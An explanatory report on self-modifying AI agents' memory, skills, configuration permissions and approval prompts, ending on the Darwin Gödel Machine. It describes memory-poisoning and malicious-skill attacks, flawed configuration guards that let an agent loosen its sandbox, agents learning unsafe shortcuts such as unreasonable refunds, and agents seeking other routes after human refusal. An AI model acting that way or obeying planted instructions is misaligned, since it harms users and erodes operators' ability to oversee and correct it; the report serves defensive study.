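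| Tools | Agents wrote tools and reused them in riskier situations | Unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average | Scanning new tools for flaws (proposed but not tested) |
| Tools | Agents turned outside code with hidden malicious parts into tools | The best model refused 7.28% of the time | An instruction to check for safety: 69.0% |
| Workflow | An optimiser rearranged a coding agent's steps to raise its test scores | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%; attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1% | A safety reminder at one step: 13.1% and 77.5% |

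The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models and tests differ and the tool experiments have no baseline. Still, in the memory experiment, the agent's refusals fell by nearly half while its weights and code stayed the same, which doesn't fit the common view that saved notes are a minor change.

The workflow result shows that a harmful change can look innocent. The optimised version generated three answers and combined them into one. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and when the request was for malicious software, the most detailed answer could be the one that worked.

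Shao and colleagues also studied agents that learn unsafe behavior from positive feedback. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. None of the models acted unsafely without the history, but with it several leading models, including GPT-5, took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases. The histories were written to be tempting, so this figure shows that models are susceptible but is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply, though each check used only ten test questions.

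Both sets of experiments used models that newer ones have since overtaken, and the size of the effect may well have changed.

### Planted memories

An attacker might corrupt an agent's memory deliberately, since agents save notes about emails, web pages and conversations that other people write. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen and colleagues planted false entries in the stores used by a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that handled health records. The attack worked at least 80% of the time on average, although fewer than one entry in a thousand was false. Performance on ordinary requests dropped by 1% or less, so an operator who only checks that the agent still does its job would probably not notice the attack.

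The most direct defence is to limit whose words can cause the agent to write to its files, as Ouroboros does for its identity profile. Hermes Agent can require the user's approval before saving a note, which gives the user a chance to catch a false one, but only if it looks false. A harness can also record where each entry came from and leave out entries from strangers when a task involves money or private data.

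If a false entry gets through, checks outside the model limit the damage, as they would with the calendar assistant's false note about approved bookings. The "for reference only" reminder is easy to add and may also help, but Shao and colleagues tested it on an agent's own experience, not on entries designed to deceive. Even there, it removed less than half of the increase in attack success.

### Reading, correcting and deleting memories

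Memory files are easy to open, but it isn't obvious who should be allowed to read them, because one agent may hold notes about many people. Ouroboros's longest-running copy has talked with about 3,600 people and shares one context across all its channels. Private correspondence stays out of its public logs, though some of it can enter the agent's non-public reasoning. People who talk to such an agent can't see which notes, about themselves or others, are shaping its replies. The operator presumably can, but the Ouroboros copy has accumulated 227 MB of memory files, far more than anyone could check line by line.

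A user should be able to correct a false note about herself. The New York example shows that adding a correction may not be enough, because the old note can still outrank it. The system has to replace or retire the old entry. When several people share an agent, someone also has to decide whose correction counts.

Deletion is harder still, because removing a note doesn't remove what the agent has already copied from it into a summary or a skill. The agent's own ability to delete memories also needs limits, because a deleted memory may be the only explanation of why it acted as it did. Hermes Agent takes a sensible precaution by queueing the deletions that its background review proposes.

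Even a reviewer who can read every entry can't tell from the wording how strongly an entry will affect the agent's behaviour. Each piece of experience in Zhao and colleagues' study was harmless by itself, so a reviewer would have had no reason to reject it, yet unsafe behaviour became more common as agents retrieved more entries at once. The effect also varied with the model and the test. The same kind of experience raised GPT-4o's attack success rate by 13 points on BrowserART and by about 7 on another set of web tasks.

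A reviewer can learn more by running the agent with and without the new entries, on both ordinary and harmful requests, and comparing its behavior. The result holds only for that model and that set of memories, so the reviewer would need to repeat the test as the memory grows.

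## Learned skills and self-made tools

A memory may record that a company's staging server takes a minute to restart. A skill records how to deploy a website to that server: which tests to run first, which script to start and how to check the result. An agent could work out these steps every time, but a saved procedure is quicker and, if it's correct, more reliable.

### From a solved task to a saved skill

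The idea became well known through Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built it on GPT-4 and let it set its own goals, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. For each goal, the model wrote a short program, the harness ran it in the game, and the model corrected it using the errors and the state of the game. If the model judged that the program had reached the goal, Voyager saved it with a description of what it did. For a later goal, Voyager searched the descriptions and put the programs whose descriptions matched best in the prompt. Zhou, Hu and colleagues call such skills composable, meaning that a new program for making a pickaxe can call the old one for collecting wood.

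Current agents follow much the same sequence. They solve a task, extract the procedure, test it, name and describe it, and save it as a skill, which they later select by its description. Testing is easy in Minecraft because the agent can check whether the pickaxe is in its inventory. An agent that saves a procedure for filing expenses may have no such check, and then the only evidence for the skill is that the procedure seemed to work once.

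### What a skill looks like

Many skills now share a format that Anthropic introduced, a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. It has become an open standard, and Hermes Agent follows it too. Here is an invented example, with section headings from Hermes Agent's template:

```
---
name: deploy-staging
description: Deploys the company website to the staging server.
  Use when the user asks to deploy or update the staging site.
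---
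## Procedure
1. Run the tests. Stop if any of them fail.
2. Run scripts/deploy.sh.
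## Pitfalls
The server takes about a minute to restart. Wait before
reporting an error.
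## Verification
Open the staging site and check that the version number is new.
```

The Agent Skills *Specification*, which defines the standard, requires only a name and a description for each skill. As with OpenClaw's skills, the model first receives only a list, and it opens a skill's full file when a request such as "Deploy the staging site" matches the description. Each entry in the list takes up about 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and the full file should stay under 5,000 tokens. Long reference documents can go in separate files, which the model opens only when a task requires them.

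The agent therefore chooses a skill based on one or two sentences of description. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description, because it mentions neither what the skill can do with a PDF nor when to use it. An agent may never open a skill described this way, even if the skill is good.

### How Hermes Agent writes and revises skills

Hermes Agent writes skills without being asked. It should do so after completing a task that took five or more tool calls, or after running into errors, according to a copy of Nous Research's *Skills System* on another website. Users can also request a skill, and the original *Skills System* describes a command, /learn, that turns a web page, a folder of documents or work just done in a conversation into one. For a whole book, the agent writes a short main file and a separate file for each chapter, and opens the chapter files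 when a question requires them. The resulting skill contains more knowledge than procedure and is hard to distinguish from a memory.

The agent can later edit or delete any of its skills, including those that other people wrote. Nous Research now warns on its own page that this includes skills in folders shared by several agents, if the operating system lets the agent write to the folder. Operators may not expect this, and the copy on the other website labels such folders "read-only". To keep a skill unchanged, an operator has to set file permissions that stop the agent from changing it.

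Nous Research advertises *Hermes Agent* as becoming more capable the longer it runs, but controlled tests of self-written skills have had mixed results.

### Tools made in the middle of a task

An agent can make something reusable before it finishes a task. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent that starts with only a command line and writes scripts to use as tools while it works. After every step, the harness adds a short message asking the model whether a new tool would help.

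Some of the tools correct small weaknesses in standard commands. If the agent uses sed to replace a line that doesn't exist, the command changes nothing and gives no warning, so the agent may carry on as if it had fixed the bug. The agent wrote an editing tool that prints a warning in this case. Other tools suit only one problem, such as a script that displays library catalogue records in readable form. The agent could hardly have planned that script in advance, because it had to start on the problem to find out that the records mattered.

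Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70.6% of 500 software problems without tool-making and 75.4% with it, while the average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68. In a smaller test on 50 of the problems, the gain was larger, from 62% to 76%. When the model received the instructions at the start but no reminders to reflect, it solved 64%, although it made nearly as many tools (2.92 per problem instead of 3.28). Xia and colleagues conclude that the reminders lead to more useful tools. They may be right, but they didn't test the reminders without tool-making, so reflection alone might have helped.

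Tool-making also needs a capable model. GPT-5-Nano, a small model, fell from 44% to 14% because it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop.

Live-SWE-agent makes its own tools but discards them after each task, so making them doesn't modify the agent in a lasting way. Saving them as skills would, and Xia and colleagues propose this as a next step.

### Why skills cut across the levels

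If the deployment skill contains only the numbered steps, it is advice that the model may misread or ignore. Including the script deploy.sh makes part of the procedure run the same way every time. If the agent adds the step "When the script fails, correct it and save the new version", the skill also changes the agent.

A skill can also affect the configuration. The standard has an optional field, allowed-tools, that lists tools the skill may use without further approval. An entry such as Bash(git:*) covers every command of the version-control program git. The field is experimental and not every harness supports it, but in those that do, a skill can grant permissions as well as give instructions. In Hermes Agent, a skill can add its own settings to the main configuration file and request passwords or access keys for outside services.

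Ren and colleagues account for this variety by defining a skill as a saved, reusable update to the agent. The agent might store the update as a tool, a prompt, a memory, control logic or new weights. It is the same skill wherever it is stored, as long as it encodes the same change. Some skills, like the deployment procedure, run many times. Others run once and make a permanent change, as an installer does. A skill of this kind might add a feature to the agent's own source code.

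This definition explains why skills fit badly into a ranking by location, but it is so broad that almost any improvement an agent saves could count as a skill. A reviewer still has to open the folder to find out whether it contains advice, a program or a change to the agent.

### Do self-written skills help?

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks, each with and without human-written skills. A fixed test script determined whether the agent had passed. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts per task, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

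The largest gains came from specialised details that the model lacked or didn't use unprompted. In one task, the agent had to use flow records to identify rivers at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents passed 1.9% of the time, often because they invented their own statistical method. With a skill that specified the US Geological Survey's standard method and the functions that carry it out, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

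However, the benchmark favours human-written skills, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. The average gain of 16.6 points is therefore probably higher than an operator would see on ordinary work.

For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also tested skills that the agents wrote themselves. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

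| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills made all three agents worse. Li and colleagues read a selection of the runs to find out why. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they checked, the agent never opened the new skills. Claude Code sometimes wrote the skill instead of doing the task. In one case it had already produced a correct 3D file, but the run ended while it was still writing the skill.

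Other skills contained mistakes that the agent relied on in the second session. In one skill, the agent had written that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the resulting conversion made the object's mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. This example is debatable, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to also accept answers based on millimetres.

These explanations don't fully account for the result. If an agent never opens a skill, its score should stay about the same, not drop by 11 points. Some runs were missing, but counting them all as failures would explain only about 3 points for Gemini CLI and 1 for Codex. Li and colleagues also chose to read runs with extreme results, so other runs may have failed for other reasons.

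The clearest success is also doubtful. For a task about fixing a web page, the agent wrote a skill that named the exact faulty components and listed every item the test would check. The second session passed, but the skill had given it the answers and would have helped little on a different page. Zhou, Hu and colleagues argue more generally that a saved change should get credit only for what it adds to later work, not for the task that produced it.

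Two other results are less negative. In an earlier edition of SkillsBench, summarised in *SoK* (2026), self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points on average. In *Skill∞* (2026), a newer test on SkillsBench tasks, they lowered it from 45.5% to 42.9%. The same test included a method that automatically optimises a generic skill. Agents with the optimised skills passed 60.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills. That lead is small and was reported by the method's own developers, but the optimised skills' lead of almost 18 points over plain self-written ones is harder to dismiss.

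The models in these tests can evidently use good skills, and an automatic method can produce them, but a first draft isn't enough. Hermes Agent works somewhat differently from both kinds of test, because it saves procedures that have worked and revises them later. That should avoid some of the errors in SkillsBench, where the agent had to write instructions for a task it hadn't solved. Before letting the agent keep a skill, an operator can test whether the skill helps by giving the agent several new tasks of the same type, with and without it.

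### When a library grows too large

SkillsBench gives some reason to keep a library small. Tasks that came with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. Skills with the longest instructions added 0.7 points, and those of standard length added 21.5. But these figures compare different tasks, and only five tasks had the longest instructions, so the number and length of the skills may not explain the differences.

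*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the tasks the same and changing how the agent gets its skills. In the easiest condition, the agent must load the right skills. In the second, it decides whether to load them. In the third, it is offered five skills, which include the right ones and irrelevant ones from a collection of 34,000. Performance fell substantially across the three conditions, though the right skills were always available. This suggests that an agent can have trouble choosing skills even from a small library.

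Extra skills also take up space in the prompt. At 100 tokens each, a library of 200 skills uses 20,000 tokens before the user asks for anything. Agents can also choose the wrong skill. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work on larger libraries that traced failures to such choices partway through a task.

Duplicate skills are easy to detect if they have the same name. When two folders contain a skill called "deploy", Hermes Agent uses the one from the folder with higher priority and logs a warning about the other. If both are in the same folder, it asks for the full path. Neither rule helps when two skills with different names, such as "deploy-staging" and "update-test-site", do the same job in slightly different ways.

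Hermes Agent has a separate maintenance program, the Curator, for this and for outdated skills. According to CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, the Curator tracks how often the agent uses each skill, archives stale ones and suggests which to combine. But frequency of use is a weak sign of quality. The calendar skill that still adds an hour after the developers have fixed the bug might run every day, while a correct procedure for the annual accounts runs once a year.

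A correct skill can still make an agent perform worse. Human-written skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. In some cases the skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, and in others it displaced a better approach that the model would have used without the skill. Li and colleagues suggest that every skill should state when not to use it and give a simpler fallback. This seems a sensible rule for agent-written skills too.

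### Skills from public collections

Hermes Agent can install skills from several public collections, including ClawHub and LobeHub. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million public skills in 2026, compared with 37,000 in a snapshot from that January. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of distinct skills is lower.

The public skills averaged 6.2 out of 12 for quality, compared with 10.1 for the skills in the benchmark, which is another reason to expect less from a typical download than the benchmark suggests. The ratings cover completeness, clarity, specificity and examples but not safety, so a carefully written malicious skill could score well.

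A malicious skill can include a script that steals a password directly, or text that instructs the agent to send the password somewhere. Models are a poor defence against such scripts. Shao and colleagues found that even the best model they tested usually accepted outside code with hidden malicious parts unless it had instructions to check for safety.

Hermes Agent therefore scans a skill before installing it. It quarantines the files, checks them for warning signs such as hidden text, instructions meant to take over the agent and commands that send out passwords, and records the findings. It also scans skills that come with a code project. The user must first declare the project trustworthy, but any update can change the files, so Hermes Agent rescans a skill whenever its content changes.

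Such a scanner should catch crude attacks and known tricks. It is less likely to catch a script that downloads its harmful part later, since that part isn't in the folder during the scan. It also can't judge whether ordinary advice is good. "Skip the tests if they take too long" contains nothing suspicious, but an agent that follows it could put a broken website online. Too many warnings are also a problem. Nous Research offers a second scanner, from Nvidia, that sometimes mistakes a standard git address for someone's private email address, though its findings never block an installation.

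A digital signature shows who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since. Hermes Agent provides part of this protection by recording a fingerprint of each skill's content, which reveals later changes. A signature doesn't show that a skill is safe, because a careless or malicious publisher can sign a bad one.

Sandboxing limits what a script can reach if the other checks fail, but it protects less when the skill legitimately needs a password or access key. Once the user has supplied the keys a skill requests, Hermes Agent passes them into the sandbox, where a malicious script could misuse them and, if it has internet access, send them out. A sandbox for scripts also doesn't help if the agent follows instructions in the skill's text to send private data through its normal email tool. To prevent that, the harness needs to limit the email tool itself.

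### Who answers for a shared skill

Suppose an agent writes the deployment skill, its operator publishes it, and thousands of other agents install it. The script deletes old backups to make room for the new version. This was harmless on the original server, but on some of the others it destroys the only copies.

The agent that wrote the skill can't warn anyone or pay for the damage, so people have to answer for it. The publisher seems best placed to answer for faults in the published version, because only the publisher knows how the agent came to write the skill and what tests it passed. The operators who installed it bear some responsibility too, because they decided what their agents were allowed to delete. The people who run the public collection can withdraw the skill and warn users, but they can't remove copies that are already installed by withdrawing it.

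The standard format makes even this simple division hard to apply. A SKILL.md file is valid without an author's name, and it has no dedicated field for whether an agent wrote the skill or how it was tested. Publishers can choose to add these details.

The copies may also diverge, because Hermes Agent can revise the skills it installs. The script that deleted the backups on one server may therefore differ from the one the publisher released. The recorded fingerprint shows whether the skill has changed since installation, but the operator also needs an edit history to find out who or what changed it.

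## Configuration and permissions

A malicious skill can do only what the agent's settings allow. If the agent can change those settings too, a limit that holds during one task may no longer apply in the next.

### What the settings control

OpenClaw keeps its settings in openclaw.json. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration reference*, every field is optional and has a default, so the file needs only the settings that differ. The table shows the kinds of settings that matter most for an agent that modifies itself.

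| Setting | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model the harness calls | A cheaper model for routine work |
| Prompts | Extra text the harness gives the model | "Answer in Portuguese" |
| Tools | Which tools the model can request | No command line |
| Connected servers | Separate programs that supply more tools through a shared protocol, MCP | A server that reads news feeds |
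| Sandbox | Which files the tools can reach | Read-only access to the agent's folder |
| Network access | Which addresses the agent can contact | One code-hosting site and nothing else |
| Approval rules | Which actions wait for a person | Ask before every new kind of command |

OpenClaw has five approval modes for commands on the host computer. "Deny" blocks every command, "allowlist" runs only those known to be safe, "ask" refers each new kind of command to a person, and "full" skips the ordinary prompts. According to OpenClaw's *Permission modes*, in "auto" a model reviews commands first and refers them to a person only when it can't safely approve them.

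The sandbox setting also affects changes at other levels. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, sandboxed tools can't access the agent's own folder by default, but the operator can give them read-only or read-write access. The agent's memory and self-description files are in that folder, so this setting can determine whether the agent's file tools can edit them.

### A settings change, step by step

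Suppose a user wants the agent to answer every message in its Telegram groups, not only those that mention it by name. OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* describes how a program makes such a change.

1. It looks up the schema, the formal description of which settings exist and what values they accept, for the relevant part of the file.
2. It fetches the current settings and a hash, a short fingerprint of that version.
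3. It submits a patch containing only the part to change, along with the hash. Here the asterisk stands for all groups:

```
{ channels: { telegram: { groups: { "*": { requireMention: false } } } } }
```

4. The gateway rejects the patch if the hash shows that the settings have changed in the meantime. Otherwise it validates the new settings and writes them to the file.
5. The gateway applies the change while running, or restarts if the setting requires it, and reports which settings changed.

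A patch leaves out most of the file, so the gateway needs rules for combining the two. Groups of settings merge, and an empty value deletes a setting. A patch that would remove entries from a list fails unless it explicitly names that list. Otherwise, an agent that had seen only part of a long list could send back the shortened version and silently delete entries from the operator's own restrictions. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's page also describes a limit of 30 writes a minute for programs and a minimum of 30 seconds between restarts, which should slow down an agent caught in a loop.

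Validation checks only that the new value has the right form. It accepts "Sandbox: off" as well as "requireMention: false", so OpenClaw needed a separate guard to stop the agent from changing some settings.

### A guard that missed settings twice

In early 2026, OpenClaw's agent could itself submit configuration patches through a tool called gateway, which was available only in the owner's sessions. As a safeguard, the tool refused to change settings on a protected list.

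The list of protected settings was incomplete in versions before 2026.4.20, according to OSV's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. The guard didn't cover the sandbox policy, the enabling of plugins, the gateway's authentication and encryption, the connected tool servers, or several protections for files and internal network addresses. A model following a malicious instruction, perhaps one hidden in an email, could have made lasting changes to any of these. The advisory, published on 25 April, rates the severity as medium because the flaw didn't let an outsider take over the gateway directly. Version 2026.4.20 extended the list and made the guard cover settings that apply to a single agent and changes to individual list entries.

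Ten days later, a second advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), reported that the extended list still had gaps. The developers maintained the list by hand, and it had not kept up with the settings. The agent could still change some settings that affected command execution, network traffic, credential forwarding and the operator's policies. This time the severity was high. Neither advisory reports that anyone had exploited the flaw.

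Version 2026.4.23 reversed the rule, so the tool accepted changes only to a few prompt and model settings and to the setting for mentions in group chats. It would still have accepted the Telegram change described above.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Let C be the set of all settings in the current version, D a list of forbidden settings and A a list of permitted ones. The settings the agent can write, W, are then

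W = C \ D with a forbidden list

W = C ∩ A with a permitted list

If the developers add a setting and forget to update the list, the agent can change the new setting if the list names forbidden settings, but not if it names permitted ones. Suppose a program's forbidden list contains every sensitive setting, and the developers then add 20 more sensitive settings but list only 18. The agent can now change two settings that it shouldn't. With a permitted list, forgetting to list new settings would leave the agent unable to change some harmless ones.

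Wrongly blocking a setting is also easier to notice than leaving one unprotected, because a user whose request fails will probably complain, whereas an unprotected setting causes no trouble until someone misuses it. In OpenClaw, plugins and chat channels add their own settings, so the people who maintain the list may not know about all of them.

A permitted list makes the agent less useful, though. The calendar assistant whose computer is set to Berlin time probably couldn't correct the time zone under the rule in version 2026.4.23, so someone else would have to. The assistant might instead write a skill that adds an hour to each booking. That fix would be less transparent and, as in the earlier example, could break after an update.

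The list restricts which settings the agent can change, but not necessarily what it puts in them. If a prompt setting is on the list, the agent might be able to add "Don't ask before spending money" to it. The guard also covers only one route to the file, so an agent with unrestricted file access could edit openclaw.json directly. OpenClaw records such edits in a change history, which helps the operator discover them but doesn't prevent them.

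### From a permitted list to delegated changes

OpenClaw has since removed the gateway tool's ability to write settings. The agent now sends its request to a separate setup agent, which can perform only a fixed set of operations, such as changing a setting or installing a plugin.

According to an earlier edition of OpenClaw's documentation, the setup agent could change almost anything a user could, apart from a short list of exceptions that included stored credentials. This was another forbidden list, but a person had to approve each change in the operator's own interface. If a setting was missing from the list, the operator would therefore be asked to approve any change to it, whereas with the previous forbidden list the agent could have changed it without asking.

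Restricted sessions currently require a person to approve the exact change within 10 minutes, using a button or a special command. Writing "yes" in the chat isn't enough. In a session with Full Access, permitted changes take effect without a prompt by default, but the operator can require approval there too.

The operator can also give an agent standing approval for such changes. According to OpenClaw, this approval can authorise a change that enables commands on the host even if the agent's own command tool is off. An operator who turns off the tool but grants standing approval may therefore leave the agent a way to run commands. The agent can't broaden the approval without the operator, but that limit doesn't help if the operator has already granted too much.

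### NanoClaw's graded permissions

NanoClaw is another personal agent. It runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. NanoClaw's *Agent self-modification* sets different rules for different kinds of change.

| What changes | Who decides | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, standing instructions and persona | The agent | Edit the files or restore a backup |
| Software packages | An administrator | Remove the package, rebuild and restart |
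| Tool servers | An administrator | Remove the server and restart |
| The main configuration file and source code | The agent can't edit them directly | Depends on how the change was made |

When a NanoClaw agent requests a package or a tool server, an administrator receives a message with the details, the agent's reason, and buttons to approve or reject the request. If the administrator approves it, the host program, which runs outside the container, makes the change and restarts the agent. If the administrator rejects it, they can add a one-line reason, which NanoClaw passes on to the agent. NanoClaw's stated reason for requiring approval is that an agent controlled by a malicious instruction would ask for this kind of new capability.

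The gate applies to lasting installations. The agent can install a package in its temporary workspace without asking, and the package isn't available in other sessions. This is convenient for trying out a package, but its code still runs, so the container has to limit any damage.

Changes to source code go to a builder agent in its own container. According to *self-customize*, Tessl's copy of the skill that gives NanoClaw's agent these rules, the builder should reject any task of more than 200 new lines or 150 modified lines, so that a person can realistically read the result. Larger features have to be split into several tasks. The limit is sensible, but the requesting agent passes it to the builder as an instruction, so it works only if both models follow it. The requesting agent reviews the builder's summary before confirming the change with the user, so a user who relies on that conversation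 may never see the diff.

This grading roughly follows the usual ranking, in which memory is the shallowest kind of change and source code the deepest. It works better than the ranking suggests because the host enforces the rules for packages and servers. But the agent can freely rewrite its standing instructions, which may change how it uses the email tool it already has. NanoClaw keeps no approval record of these edits, and the folder isn't under version control, so an operator who wants to know when an instruction changed has to set up separate tracking.

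### NemoClaw's settings directory

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with additional restrictions. NVIDIA's promotional page *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (June 2026) claims that the agent can't change its settings directory and that it can't relax its own policy, even under malicious instructions.

The technical documentation contradicts the first claim. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, the directory starts out writable so that the agent can manage its settings and install skills. The operator can lock it from outside the sandbox. Until then, the agent could, for example, redirect requests meant for its model to an attacker's server. NemoClaw stores a hash of the settings file, but the agent can also write to the file that contains the hash, so a match doesn't prove that the settings are unchanged. After the operator locks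 both files, NemoClaw won't start if the hash doesn't match the settings.

The promotional claim is therefore true of a locked sandbox but not of a newly installed one. Other restrictions, such as the ban on the agent writing to the system folders, apply from the start.

Locking also stops the agent from writing to its memory, skills and plugins folders, a drawback that the promotional page doesn't mention. NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*, a preview of newer documentation, lists these folders along with the settings as covered by the lock. The agent can still record its sessions. NVIDIA recommends locking for always-on assistants that handle sensitive work. Those assistants may also have the most to gain from memory, and NanoClaw's separate rules for memory and settings would suit them better.

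NemoClaw asks the operator for approval when the agent tries to contact an address that isn't on its list of allowed addresses. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, an approval lasts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. Approving what looks like a single request therefore changes the configuration.

### What approval achieves

These designs all rely on a person at some point. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so that figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

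A better measure is how often people stop a dangerous command. The website Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's own test, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they see so many. But people missed about 83% even at the start, so reducing the number of prompts would solve only a small part of the problem. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making the classifier the default.

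In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who judged actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. In the initial sample, policies that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, and the margin of error runs from about 10 to 40 points. The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that replacing approval prompts with a user's own rules makes an agent safer.

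Reviewers of code written by agents also become less thorough. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that they approved more changes over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back their comments most. According to the paper, this pattern fits habit better than justified trust in the agent, though the study can't rule out that some of the reduced effort was reasonable.

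Some requests are hard to judge even for an attentive person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. NanoClaw's package requests have a similar weakness, because the administrator sees the package's name and the agent's stated reason, and neither reveals what the code does.

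A rejected agent may also try again. The interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that agents look for another way to do something after a refusal. If a person approves a harmful request with probability a, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − a)^k

With a = 0.40, as in the experiment on individual approval, at least one of three attempts succeeds 78% of the time. The figure could be lower if people remember what they refused, or higher if they tire of being asked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

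These studies cover commands and code, and none measures how well people judge an agent's changes to its own settings. Such changes are probably rarer than commands, and a prompt that reads "Sandbox: on → off" is easier to understand than a long command, but a change approved by mistake stays in effect longer. Operators could require approval only for lasting changes that widen the agent's access, and have the harness block anything they would never accept.

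They can also check whether the approval step still works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't increase when the agent's actions become more complex. A more direct check would be to include occasional harmless test requests that the reviewer should reject, and count how many are approved.

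## Agents that rewrite their own source code to score higher

OpenClaw and NanoClaw can hold a lasting change until a person approves it, but some research systems have no such step. Their agents repeatedly edit their own programs, and the systems use test scores to select which versions to build on. The idea of a program that judges its own rewrites predates language models, but a prominent early design required a proof instead of the score that current systems use.

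### From proof to testing

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. According to the historical overview *2006* (2007), the machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its software and what is known about its environment. It also has a utility function, which is a formal statement of its goal, and a proof searcher that works through pairs of programs and proofs. When the searcher finds a proof that running the paired program would increase utility, the machine runs that program to rewrite itself.

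*Gödel Machines* also requires the machine to prove, before rewriting itself, that it would gain nothing by continuing to search for a different rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck with a change that looks good now but blocks a better one. It could delete its own proof searcher if it proved that this was best. The guarantee depends on the quality of the axioms and the utility function, though. A proven improvement could still damage something the designers care about if the utility function omits it.

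Nobody can prove that an edit will improve an agent that relies on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that runs tests, which seems useful to a coding agent but may confuse it if the tool was designed for a different setup. The effect also depends on how the model was trained. The paper therefore replaces proof with an experiment in which the edited agent attempts a set of coding tasks and receives a score.

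A score is weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only the tasks in the test and varies from run to run as the model's answers change. A system that keeps only the changes that raise its score can also get stuck, because it will reject a change that makes it slightly worse now but would allow a large improvement later.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine deals with the second weakness by keeping an archive of old versions, and it can build new versions from any of them. It starts with one simple coding agent, which has a command line and a file editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. The system runs for 80 rounds of five steps each.

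1. *Choose a parent.* The system picks an agent from the archive.
2. *Diagnose a failure.* A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. *Edit.* The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. *Test.* The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, the best agents attempt another 140.
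5. *Store.* The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent is random but weighted. If agent i has score α_i and n_i working children, its weight is

w_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α_i − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n_i)

and its chance of selection is w_i divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few children. An agent with a perfect score has nothing left to gain and drops out. Here is how the rule works for an invented archive of three agents:

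| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 11% |

The best agent gets less than a quarter of the attempts because it already has four children, while the worst still gets one in nine.

The agents can edit their tools, prompts and workflow, but not the selection rule, the archive, the tests, the diagnosis step or the model's weights. All the code runs in a sandbox with time limits.

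### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvement over the first agent matters more here than the scores themselves, which are modest by current standards because the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini.

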